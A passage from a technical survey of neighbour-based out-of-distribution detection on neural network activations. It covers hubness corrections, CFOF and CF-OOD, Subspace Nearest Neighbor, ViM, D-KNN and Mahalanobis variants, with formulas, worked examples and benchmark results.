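Only the local outlier factor separates both familiar queries from both OOD ones. This one-dimensional example is much easier than a real activation space, but the comparison suggests that unequal spread alone is not a reason to prefer overlap. Overlap may still help detect inputs in the gaps between familiar classes, which neighbour distance often misses. A detector that uses overlap this way also needs a score that measures how far the input is from the familiar data.

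### Evidence on neural activations

No published study appears to have tested plain shared-neighbour similarity as an OOD score on neural activations. Researchers apply neighbour overlap to activations, but mostly for other purposes.

Shared-neighbour similarity is commonly used to compare layers. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) measures the share of an image's nearest neighbours that two layers of a network have in common. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) does the same across different language models, using cosine distance. Both average over many inputs, so their results describe layers rather than individual inputs.

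In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) score a single input by comparing its neighbour lists across several pretrained models and counting the reference points that appear consistently. If only one model is available, they create variants by adding random noise to its parameters. The score estimates whether later tasks built on the models' activations will give accurate results for that input. They stress that this differs from OOD detection. They prove that an input with no consistent neighbours is either OOD or unreliable, so a low score alone cannot establish that an input is OOD.

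Image retrieval is a closer parallel because it compares the neighbour lists of two images in the same activation space. *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (2017) uses list overlap to find other photographs of the same person, and *Ada-NETS* (2022) uses it to group photographs of faces. The 2017 paper recommends combining overlap with the original distance because overlap alone does not discriminate well enough.

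Zaid, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images*, turned that combination into an OOD detector, which is the nearest thing to a direct test. They measured the distance between a new image x and a training image t as

d*(x, t) = 0.7 J(x, t) + 0.3 d(x, t),

where d is Euclidean distance and J is Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of common neighbours divided by the number of different points in the two lists combined. The OOD score is the median of d* over the 15 closest training images.

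Their neighbour lists are stricter than ordinary ones. They start from pairs in which each image is among the other's nearest neighbours, then add some neighbours of neighbours. A remote image has nearest neighbours but is unlikely to be among theirs. The mutual-neighbour requirement and the Euclidean term both address the blind spot in the eight-point example.

The network was a DenseNet-121 trained on eight classes of skin lesion. The six OOD sets included healthy skin, lesions covered by black boxes, tissue samples and ImageNet photographs. Adding the neighbour-overlap component raised average AUROC from 96.8% to 98.4% and lowered FPR95 from 9.9% to 5.2%. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 98.2%, but it was tuned on OOD examples, unlike the overlap detector.

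Zaid and colleagues did not test neighbour overlap without the Euclidean term, or neighbour lists without the mutual requirement, so their results do not show that shared neighbours alone caused the improvement. Training the network to push altered versions of its training images away from the real ones contributed more than the score did. Without that training, AUROC fell to 88.4%.

Near-OOD inputs remained difficult to detect. When Zaid and colleagues left one type of skin lesion out of training and used it as the OOD set, AUROC was 62% to 74%, depending on the type, and the detector accepted 64% to 93% of the unfamiliar lesions. On malaria images, the equivalent test gave AUROCs of 81% to 92%.

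## Hubs and reverse-neighbour scores

Zaid and colleagues treated two images as neighbours only if each was in the other's list of nearest neighbours. In high-dimensional data, many neighbour relations fail this test because a few points, called hubs, appear in the lists of many others. Hubs can make an unfamiliar input look close to the reference set. A reverse-neighbour score measures how readily the new input would appear in the reference points' own lists.

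### How hubs arise

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, counted how often each point x appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. This reverse-neighbour count, N_k(x), always averages k because every point has k nearest neighbours, so if some points appear very often, others must appear rarely.

In one experiment, 10,000 points were drawn uniformly from a cube, and each point's count was the number of other points that had it among their five nearest neighbours (k = 5). In 3 dimensions the counts followed a binomial distribution, as they would if the neighbour lists were random. In 20 and 100 dimensions the distribution had a long right tail, made up mostly of points near the centre. The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.02 in 3 dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100.

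Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this with Pythagoras' theorem. Measured from the centre, two independent Gaussian vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖².

A point with a slightly smaller ‖x‖ is slightly closer to nearly every other point. Because distances concentrate, this small difference is enough to put it in many nearest-neighbour lists.

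Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, gives a formula for n points with very many independent features:

N_k(x) ≈ n Φ( [ √(κ + 3) Φ⁻¹(k/n) − √(κ − 1) z ] / 2 ).

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the point's squared distance from the mean exceeds the average, and κ is the kurtosis of the features, which measures how heavy their tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. With 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 10, a point at the average distance (z = 0) appears in about 0.8 lists, while a point at z = −3 appears in about 480.

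Radovanović and colleagues measured the asymmetry of the counts by their skewness, the average of (N_k − μ)³ divided by σ³, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension.

They also shuffled each feature's values separately, which destroys the correlations but keeps each feature's distribution. On handwritten digits with 216 features, skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49. Correlated activations should therefore produce fewer hubs than the same number of independent features. Principal component analysis removed hubs only when it cut the number of features below the intrinsic dimension, which also discards information.

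Hubs in real data tend to sit near cluster centres. For the same digits, a point's count had a correlation of −0.11 with its distance to the overall mean and −0.69 with its distance to the nearest cluster centre, though Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. In a classifier's activations, hubs are likely to sit near the class centres.

### Hubs in modern embeddings

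Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in the activations of four image networks and CLAP, an audio network, using lists of five neighbours. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of points would appear in these lists slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of points would appear in none. The ranges in the table cover four image collections.

| Network | Features | Frequency of the top 1%, relative to average | Points in no list |
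| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| CLAP | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

Of the image networks, DINOv2 is the least affected by hubs, even though it had the highest effective dimension of any model family in Raju's measurements on CIFAR-10. A high effective dimension is evidently not enough to produce the worst hubs.

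Feature normalisation, which Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector depends on, only partly solves the problem. Averaged over the networks and data sets, it lowered the relative frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 and the share of points that appear in no neighbour list from 20% to 12%. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, but activations are denser in some directions than others, and points in denser regions tend to appear in more neighbour lists.

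Text embeddings have hubs too. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found a skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 for four pretrained sentence models on a collection of newsgroup posts. In one model they trained themselves, some of the largest hubs were blank documents. Of the 268 texts in the collection that were empty or held only spaces, ten each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists. A reference set for OOD detection can also contain such defects, so its most frequent neighbours are worth inspecting by hand.

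### What hubs do to a neighbour detector

An input that has nothing in common with the reference data still has nearest neighbours, and these are often hubs, which shorten its k-th-neighbour distance. Hubs also shorten this distance for familiar inputs, so the harm to detection depends on whether they shorten it more for familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

The worst case is an input at the centre of a cloud of reference vectors. With 10,000 reference vectors of 2,000 uncorrelated features with variance 1, a familiar input has a tenth-neighbour distance of about 60. A vector exactly at the mean has one of about 42, because the squared distance between two vectors is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the mean, and one of those is zero here. It would score as more familiar than any real input, although the region around the mean contains no data. Mahalanobis distance fails here too,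 since the distance to the mean is zero. Normalising the vectors rules out the centre of the sphere, but an input can still land near the middle of a class.

Salvy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in metrics that score generated images by whether they lie within the neighbour distances of real ones. They placed real and generated points on spheres of different sizes, so the two sets never overlapped and all ten metrics should have been zero, but in high dimensions none of them was zero.

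Points that appear in no neighbour list cause the opposite error. A detector that flags inputs with a low reverse-neighbour count would flag many of them, even though some are ordinary members of the familiar data.

### Local scaling and mutual proximity

In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) tested two corrections that make neighbour relations more mutual. Both replace the original distance d(x, y) with one that also depends on each point's surroundings.

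**Local scaling** compares the distance with how far each point's own neighbours are. With σ_x for the distance from x to its k-th neighbour, the corrected distance is

LS(x, y) = 1 − exp( −d(x, y)² / (σ_x σ_y) ).

Suppose σ_x is 6, and x lies 6 away from a hub whose local scale is 4 and 6.5 away from an ordinary point whose local scale is 6. The fractions are 36/24 = 1.5 for the hub and 42.25/36 ≈ 1.17 for the ordinary point, so the ordinary point is now closer. A variant divides d(x, y) by √(μ_x μ_y), where μ_x is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an image search system in which a related correction cut the number of times the most frequent image appeared in the top ten results from 1,062 to 54.

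**Mutual proximity** uses all the distances in the data set. It is the share of other points that are farther from x than y is, and also farther from y than x is:

MP(x, y) = |{ j : d(x, j) > d(x, y) and d(y, j) > d(x, y) }| / (n − 2).

The corrected distance is 1 − MP, where MP is the mutual proximity. Among the eight points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 13, the pair 0 and 3 has a mutual proximity of 4/6, because four of the other six points, those in the upper cluster, are farther from both 0 and 3 than 0 and 3 are from each other. The pair 3 and 10 has a mutual proximity of 0. Computing mutual proximity by counting takes time proportional to n³ for a whole data set, but fitting a Gaussian to each point's distances reduces this to n².

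*A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) tested twelve methods on 50 data sets, measuring the skewness of the reverse-neighbour counts and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Local scaling, its averaging variant and mutual proximity all reduced hubs and classified significantly better than Euclidean distance. Only local scaling also significantly beat cosine distance. Most of the gains came on data sets whose initial skewness was above about 1.2.

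Shared-neighbour similarity reduced hubs too, but its accuracy was significantly below that of cosine distance. It also made fewer neighbour relations mutual. With ten neighbours, 50% of relations were mutual under the original distances, 74% after local scaling, 73% after mutual proximity and 43% after shared neighbours. The methods ranked similarly by mutual relations and by accuracy (a correlation of 0.72). Feldbauer and Flexer attribute the weaker results of shared neighbours to lost information, as Flexer and Schnitzer had before.

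Classification accuracy is only indirect evidence for OOD detection, because every test item in these experiments belonged to a known class.

### Why a correction may not transfer to new inputs

Salvy and colleagues got the best results from a version of local scaling that repeats the averaging variant until every stored point has the same average distance to its neighbours. It ranked first on all 17 combinations of network and data set, and reduced the share of points in no list from 20% to nearly zero. The corrected distance has the form

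d(x, y) · δ_x · δ_y,

with one factor δ for each stored point, which is large in dense regions and small in sparse ones.

A new input q has no such factor. Finding q's neighbours doesn't require one, because δ_q would multiply all of q's distances equally, but a detector needs δ_q to compare those distances with a threshold. Applying the same rule, which would set δ_q so that q's average neighbour distance equals that of the stored points, assumes that q comes from the same distribution, and this is what the detector is meant to test. A remote input would get a tiny factor, and its corrected average distance would be the same as the stored points'.

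Salvy and colleagues therefore compare δ_q with the average factor of q's neighbours. They reject q if the relative difference is larger than it is for 95% of stored points. Like the local outlier factor, this check tests whether a point is more isolated than its neighbours. The check uses two neighbourhood sizes because with only one, there is a range of dimensions where a point in the empty centre is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

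With the check in place, all the metrics in the sphere experiment correctly fell to zero. On real images, one metric's correlation with human judgements rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for DINOv3 on ImageNet but hardly changed for DINOv2 on bedroom photographs. These experiments evaluated image generators, and the correction has not been tested for OOD detection.

Fitting the correction to stored and new points together makes each new input's score depend on which others arrive with it. Nielsen and Hansen fitted one of their corrections this way. It gives every feature a Gaussian distribution before normalising the vectors, and combined with mutual proximity, it cut classification errors on the newsgroup posts by 7% to 9%. Joint fitting suits a fixed collection of documents better than a detector that has to judge inputs one at a time.

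### The concentration-free outlier factor

A reverse-neighbour score compares the new input's distance to each reference point y with y's distances to the other reference points, which are known in advance. It therefore needs no factor for the new input. Mutual proximity makes the same comparison, but also compares that distance with the input's distances to the other reference points.

Plain reverse-neighbour counts at a fixed k are a weak score because most points in high-dimensional data have low counts. In Angiulli's simulation with 10,000 uniformly distributed points and k = 50, about a fifth of the points had counts below 20% of the maximum in ten dimensions. In a hundred dimensions, the vast majority had counts close to zero relative to the maximum.

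Angiulli's concentration-free outlier factor (CFOF) fixes the count and varies the list length instead. For a chosen share ρ between 0 and 1,

CFOF(x) = min { k/n : N_k(x) ≥ nρ }.

The score of x is the length that nearest-neighbour lists must have, as a share of the data set, for a share ρ of the points to include x in their lists. It is therefore larger for outliers than for central points. Here x belongs to the data set, and each point counts as its own first neighbour.

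In the eight-point example, each query joins the data as a ninth point. With ρ = 0.5, at least half of the nine points must have the query in their neighbour lists, which means at least five points, counting the query itself.

- The query at 1.4 is second or third in the lists of all four points in the lower cluster, so lists of length 3 are enough. Its score is 3/9.
- The query at 6.4 is fifth in all eight lists, because every reference point has three cluster members closer to it than the query. Its score is 5/9.
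- The query at 100 is last in all eight lists and scores 9/9.

| Query | Reference lists entered at s = 4 | CFOF, ρ = 0.5 | CFOF, ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (inside a cluster) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 6.4 (between the clusters) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 (remote) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain count flags both OOD queries but cannot rank them, whereas CFOF with ρ = 0.5 puts all three queries in a sensible order. CFOF still uses ranks, so its score has a ceiling, and every query above 20 scores 1.00. This matters little here because the familiar query is far below the ceiling.

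The last column is more worrying because the OOD query looks more familiar than the one inside a cluster. With ρ = 0.6, six points must list the query, but the lower cluster supplies only four besides the query itself. The sixth has to come from the upper cluster, where the in-cluster query, 1.4, is seventh in every list and the OOD query, 6.4, is fifth. Angiulli's theorem about clusters assumes that ρ is no larger than the smallest cluster's share of the data. If each class forms one cluster, the limit on ρ would be 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 0.1% for ImageNet.

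Within that limit, CFOF adapts to clusters of different spread, as the overlap score does. When the looser cluster at 200, 210, 220 and 230 is added and ρ is lowered to 0.35, the familiar queries at 1.4 and 214 both score 0.23, and the OOD queries at 6.4 and 100 both score 0.38. One threshold therefore separates the two groups, as with the local outlier factor.

#### What "concentration-free" means

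For a single population with very many independent features, Angiulli derived

CFOF(x) ≈ Φ( [ √(κ − 1) z + 2 Φ⁻¹(ρ) ] / √(κ + 3) ).

The formula for the scores does not include the number of features, so their relative spread stays the same as that number grows. For Gaussian data and ρ = 0.01, a point at the average distance from the mean scores 0.029, and a point with z = 3 scores 0.43, about fifteen times as much. With 2,000 features, the second point's k-th-neighbour distance is only about 2% larger than the first's. Angiulli proved that k-th-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor both concentrate in this setting.

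In Angiulli's model, however, CFOF and k-th-neighbour distance both rise steadily with distance from the mean, so they put points in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so CFOF is no better a detector there. It can do better only on data that depart from the model, for example because the classes have different spreads. CFOF also doesn't solve the problem of the empty centre, since a vector at the mean would be the nearest other point to nearly every reference point and so would get a low outlier score.

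### CF-OOD on neural activations

*CF-OOD* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Zupi, 2026) applies the score to trained networks without changing or retraining them. The reference set is a sample of the training data, with activations read and normalised as in Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector. For a new input, the detector computes the distances to this sample and obtains the score from distance histograms prepared in advance, so it does not rebuild the neighbour lists for each input.

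The tests used eight OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, three collections of scenes, Tiny ImageNet and two kinds of random noise. Angiulli and colleagues report how often each method had the higher AUROC in a direct comparison.

| CF-OOD compared with | CF-OOD higher | Other method higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Energy score | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Highest class probability | 95.0% | 5.0% |
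| Mahalanobis distance | 97.5% | 2.5% |

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 comparisons per pair of methods. If so, CF-OOD beat k-th-neighbour distance 32 times, lost 6 times and tied twice. The advantage is consistent, but win rates don't measure its size. For a classifier of object photographs, most of the eight sets would be far OOD, so the results are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the familiar ones.

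Mahalanobis distance also did worse than k-th-neighbour distance in 95% of comparisons, whereas in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests it did better on three of five collections.

Angiulli and colleagues also found that the choice of ρ was not critical and that a small fraction of the training data was enough to estimate the scores. The eight-point example shows that the first finding cannot hold for every ρ when the data form separate clusters. A small sample leaves fewer points to count, although each class's share of the data stays the same. With 1,000 reference vectors from ImageNet, a share of 0.1% is a single point. Each point counts as its own first neighbour, so every input would get the same lowest score.

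## Measuring neighbours in selected directions of activation space

CF-OOD and Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector both compute Euclidean distance over every feature, including features that are of little use for telling whether an input is familiar. Two recent methods change how much each direction contributes. Subspace Nearest Neighbor trains the network to base each class on a small share of its features. D-KNN measures neighbours separately in high-variance and low-variance directions, without changing the network.

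### Training each class on a few features

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start from Houle and colleagues' finding that irrelevant features make neighbours less informative. (The abbreviation of their method, SNN, has nothing to do with shared neighbours.)

An ordinary classifier gives each class c a score, called a logit, by multiplying every feature hⱼ by a weight and adding up the products:

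f_c(x) = Σⱼ w_cj hⱼ(x).

Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds up only the s largest products, chosen separately for each class and input. If the products for a class are 3, 1, 0.5 and −2, the ordinary logit is 2.5. With s = 2 it is 4, because the sum leaves out both the weak evidence for the class (0.5) and the evidence against it (−2). Several classes can use the same feature. For example, laptops and televisions both have screens.

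The loss is still cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability, but the probabilities now come from the reduced logits. Only the selected products affect the loss, so the network has to learn a few strong features for each class. Training on CIFAR-100 took 1.89 hours, compared with 2.25 for the standard method.

Detection then works as in Sun and colleagues' method and still searches the whole activation space, not a subspace, so the name is slightly misleading. The gain comes from training the network to produce different vectors.

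#### The theoretical argument

The theorem uses Zhao and Lai's error bound for neighbour-based density estimates. Let Δ(m) be the true difference in average density between regions where familiar data are common and regions where they are rare, with m features. The difference estimated from neighbour distances, Δ̂(m), satisfies

Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O( (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2) ),

where N is the number of stored vectors. The error term grows with m, which favours fewer features. But with too few features, the true difference Δ(m) may shrink as well, so an intermediate number should work best.

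This explains little of the measured improvement. The main network, a DenseNet-101, has 342 features. With k = 20 and N = 50,000 training images, (k/N)^(1/m) would fall only from 0.98 to 0.91 if m dropped from 342 to a quarter of that, so the bound would hardly change. The detector also still uses all 342 features, so m never formally decreases.

#### Results on CIFAR-100

Ghosal and colleagues compared their method with ordinary neighbour distance on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

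| OOD images | Ordinary neighbour distance | Subspace Nearest Neighbor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 | 11.6 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 66.6 | 24.4 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 37.8 | 19.2 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 32.8 | 21.2 |
| Textures | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 93.9 | 88.2 |
| Average | 47.2 | 31.3 |

Average FPR95 fell by 15.96 points, and AUROC rose from 85.3% to 90.8%. Classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. FPR95 fell on all six collections, but cropped LSUN accounted for almost half of the average reduction, and the detector still accepted 88% of Places365 images as in-distribution.

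On a ResNet-50, FPR95 fell by less, from 53.1% to 46.0%. On a DenseNet-101, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as a near OOD set, it fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. The new training also lowered a Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10, but by less than two points on CIFAR-100.

#### How many features to keep, and which

Ghosal and colleagues trained separate networks that kept between 5% and 75% of the features for each class. All of them beat ordinary neighbour distance. Keeping 25% worked best, and performance declined at 5%, as the theory's trade-off would predict.

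The choice of features matters too. With the share fixed at 25%, selecting features at random gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and selecting the least relevant ones gave 64.0%. Random selection therefore achieved about five points of the sixteen-point reduction in FPR95, but its AUROC was no better than that of ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, raised FPR95 to 63.0%, so making the network use fewer features at a time is not enough.

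They chose the share and k using images of pure Gaussian noise, which avoids tuning on the test collections. The chosen share was 25% for the DenseNet-101 and 5% for the ResNet-50. Noise is an extreme case of far OOD, so a share chosen this way may not be best for near OOD inputs.

### Why Euclidean distance mostly measures the principal part

Directions can also be selected after training, by their variance. If the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are sorted from largest to smallest eigenvalue, the first d are the principal directions and the rest are the residual directions. With P and R for the projections onto the two groups,

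‖x − y‖² = ‖P(x − y)‖² + ‖R(x − y)‖².

For two random familiar inputs, each term is on average twice the total variance in its group. The balance therefore depends on the ratio

ρ = (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D),

where D here is the total number of features. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, measured ρ on a WideResNet-28-10. It was 28 for CIFAR-10 and 490 for CIFAR-100, which means that the principal part supplies 97% and 99.8% of the average squared distance. They attribute this to neural collapse, the tendency of activations late in training to gather tightly around their class means. The ratio also depends on where the cut is made. A cut at 95% of the variance, which their detector uses for CIFAR-100, gives a ratio of only about 19.

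Even a ratio of 19 between the total variance in the principal directions and that in the residual directions can hide a large change in the residual directions. Suppose ten principal directions have variance 9.5 each and 500 residual directions have variance 0.01 each. For Gaussian data, a familiar input's squared distance from the centre has mean 100 and standard deviation 42.5. If OOD inputs have 20% more variance in every residual direction, their mean squared distance is 1 higher than for familiar inputs, or 0.02 standard deviations. In the residual directions alone, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the same difference is 3.2 standard deviations.

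A neighbour search only partly solves this, because few stored vectors will match a new input in all ten principal directions.

### ViM: residual length and classifier confidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, had already used residual directions for OOD detection. Their score is equivalent to

α‖r(x)‖ − log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)),

where r(x) is the residual part of the activation vector, measured from an origin that removes the constant terms from the logits. The factor α makes the average scaled residual as large as the average highest logit. The second part is the energy score, so an input looks OOD if its residual is long or the classifier is unsure.

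ViM's two parts, residual length and the energy score, work best on different inputs. On BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, residual length alone had an AUROC of 97.7% on textures, compared with 81.1% for the energy score. On iNaturalist, the energy score did better, at 84.5% compared with 76.8%. The average residual was 4.65 on iNaturalist and 8.16 on textures, so the nature photographs mostly lay within the principal directions. Over four OOD collections, ViM averaged 90.9%, compared with 84.1% for residual length and 78.5% for the energy score.

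Adding the two parts does not always help. In Peng and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, ViM averaged 67.6%, while the energy score alone averaged 86.0%.

### D-KNN: separate neighbour searches

ViM measures only the length of the residual. D-KNN, Peng and colleagues' method, searches for neighbours in both groups of directions:

1. Normalise the reference vectors, compute their mean μ and find the principal directions. CIFAR-10 uses nine, because ten class means span at most nine directions around their common mean. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet use enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.
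2. Make two versions of each normalised vector z. One keeps the principal part, μ + P(z − μ), and the other the residual part, μ + R(z − μ). Divide each by its length.
3. Find the k-th-neighbour distance of a new input separately in each version, s_p and s_r.
4. Subtract from each distance the mean for familiar inputs and divide by their standard deviation, σ_p or σ_r.
5. Average the two results with equal weights. A high value means the input is suspicious.

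Adding the mean back in step 2 preserves information about the residual's size, which normalising the residual alone would discard. A longer residual turns the vector further from μ. If μ has length 0.8 and is perpendicular to the residual, a residual of length 0.08 turns the vector by about 6 degrees and one of length 0.16 by about 11.

Step 4 doesn't change how either distance ranks inputs by itself, but it stops the distance with the larger spread from dominating the average. In the example with 510 directions, the residual change of 3.2 standard deviations becomes 2.2 after averaging, because the principal score adds its own random variation. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the same change was 0.02 standard deviations.

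Peng and colleagues also offer a proof that errors vanish as familiar scores become less spread out. They assume that the gap Δ between the average familiar and OOD scores stays above a fixed minimum. The share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected is then at most 4σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of familiar scores before calibration. The proof doesn't limit the spread of OOD scores, so it doesn't rule out accepting many OOD inputs.

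#### The "Simplicity Paradox"

Peng and colleagues use this name for detectors that pick up subtle differences in content but miss very simple images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The averages cover seven OOD datasets, which differ between CIFAR and ImageNet.

| Familiar data and network | Average, ordinary neighbours | Average, D-KNN | MNIST, ordinary neighbours | MNIST, D-KNN |
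| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 30.3 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 36.8 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 23.4 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 83.5 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 54.6 | – | – |

The main result is the fall from 31.3% to 2.3% with CIFAR-100 on the WideResNet. But the digits were easy for other detectors, and the energy score accepted only 0.01% of them on the same network. Ordinary neighbour distance had no such trouble with the digits on the DenseNet-101, where D-KNN made detection slightly worse.

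About 70% of the average improvement on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet comes from MNIST and EMNIST, a similar collection that includes letters. Over the other five collections, FPR95 fell by about four points.

ImageNet results are mixed. FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0% on iNaturalist, but it rose from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures and from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because they fool detectors. Clipping high activations and then using the energy score gave a slightly better average FPR95, 53.6%, but a lower average AUROC.

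#### Gaussian noise

D-KNN's other prominent result is an AUROC of 94.9% on CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise, compared with 79.7% for a detector that uses the highest class probability. Ordinary neighbour distance already reached 93.4%, so splitting the directions added 1.5 points. FPR95 fell from 31.5% to 24.0%. Peng and colleagues do not say which of their three CIFAR networks they used.

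Average AUROC rose from 86.4% to 87.7% across seven kinds of image corruption, including blur and frost. The corrupted images still show familiar objects, so flagging them helps find a faulty camera but can be a false alarm in a system meant to tolerate poor conditions.

### Discarding, separating or whitening directions

The example with 510 directions also shows what each choice misses. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations of familiar scores, for two kinds of OOD input. Each score is a squared distance from the centre, calculated as if the covariance were known exactly.

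| Measure | 20% more variance in every residual direction | Shift of three standard deviations along one principal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance, all directions | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Principal directions only | 0 | 2.0 |
| Residual directions only | 3.2 | 0 |
| Separate scores, calibrated and averaged | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Whitened distance, all directions | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Discarding either group of directions works well when the OOD signal lies in the other. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.1% over directions 10 to 512, compared with 93.9% over all directions. The first nine, which held about 70% of the variance, reached 88.1%. In a related test, a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with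 the first nine directions and 20.5% with the rest, so the detection signal was mostly in directions of little use for classification.

Subspace Nearest Neighbor takes nearly the opposite approach by training the network to focus on features that identify classes. It would probably miss an OOD input that has a class's strongest features and differs only in details that aren't needed for classification.

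Whitening can hide a signal confined to a few directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD set. The two datasets differed almost only in the 120 directions of largest variance. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data from the Mahalanobis distance largely cancels the uninformative directions, and it raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. For Gaussian data, adding 520 directions that carry no signal to 120 that do divides the separation by √(640/120) ≈ 2.3.

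Measuring distance separately in each group loses less of the signal when only one group contains it, since combining two independent scores only divides the separation by √2. But D-KNN still uses ordinary Euclidean distance within each group. If the first principal direction has far more variance than the tenth, it can hide a shift along the tenth, just as the principal part hides the residual in an ordinary search.

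In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues use the classifier's weights rather than variance to split each activation vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. They then measure the cosine between the perpendicular part and its average direction among training images of that class. They criticise ViM for using only the residual's length, which ignores this class-specific direction. The energy score averaged an AUROC of 80.6% over five combinations of network and familiar data, compared with 81.3% for the cosine score and 84.9% for the calibrated sum of the two.

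The cosine score is less useful when unfamiliar classes closely resemble familiar ones, because their perpendicular parts point in similar directions. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, *CORE* reached 77.4%, while the energy score alone reached 79.2%.

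## Mahalanobis distance across pretrained vision models

Estimation error can ruin a Mahalanobis detector, but it is small for most large vision models. For a network with 1,024 features, ImageNet's training set provides more than a thousand images per feature to estimate the shared covariance. The detector still works far better on some of these models than on others, and a model that classifies better does not always give better detection.

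*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives the example of a SwinV2-B with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy and a ViT-B/16 with 84.5%. On NINCO, an OOD dataset whose images were checked to make sure none show ImageNet classes, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with the SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT-B/16.

### Activation lengths and the Gaussian assumption

If every class really is Gaussian with the same covariance, the lengths of activation vectors should vary only by a predictable amount. For a class with mean μ and covariance eigenvalues λᵢ, the squared length has

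mean ‖μ‖² + Σλᵢ and variance 2 Σλᵢ² + 4 Σμᵢ²λᵢ,

where μᵢ is the mean's coordinate along the i-th eigenvector. With 1,024 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and a mean of length 32, the squared length has mean 2,048 and standard deviation 78, so the lengths themselves vary by only about 2%.

Because correlated features allow more variation than that, Müller and Hein sampled vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. For SwinV2-B, the real lengths varied much more than the sampled ones, both within classes and between class averages. For ViT-B/16, the two varied by about the same amount.

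To test whether classes share a covariance, they measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared one. After whitening with the shared covariance, a class that fits it perfectly has variance 1 in every direction. The score is the average squared difference from 1 over all directions,

(2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2)),

where A is the class's whitened covariance minus the identity matrix. A class with twice the shared variance in every direction scores 1. The average over classes was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B, 0.24 for a network called DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16. In a random direction, a class's variance is therefore typically off by about 50% on the first two networks and 22% on the third.

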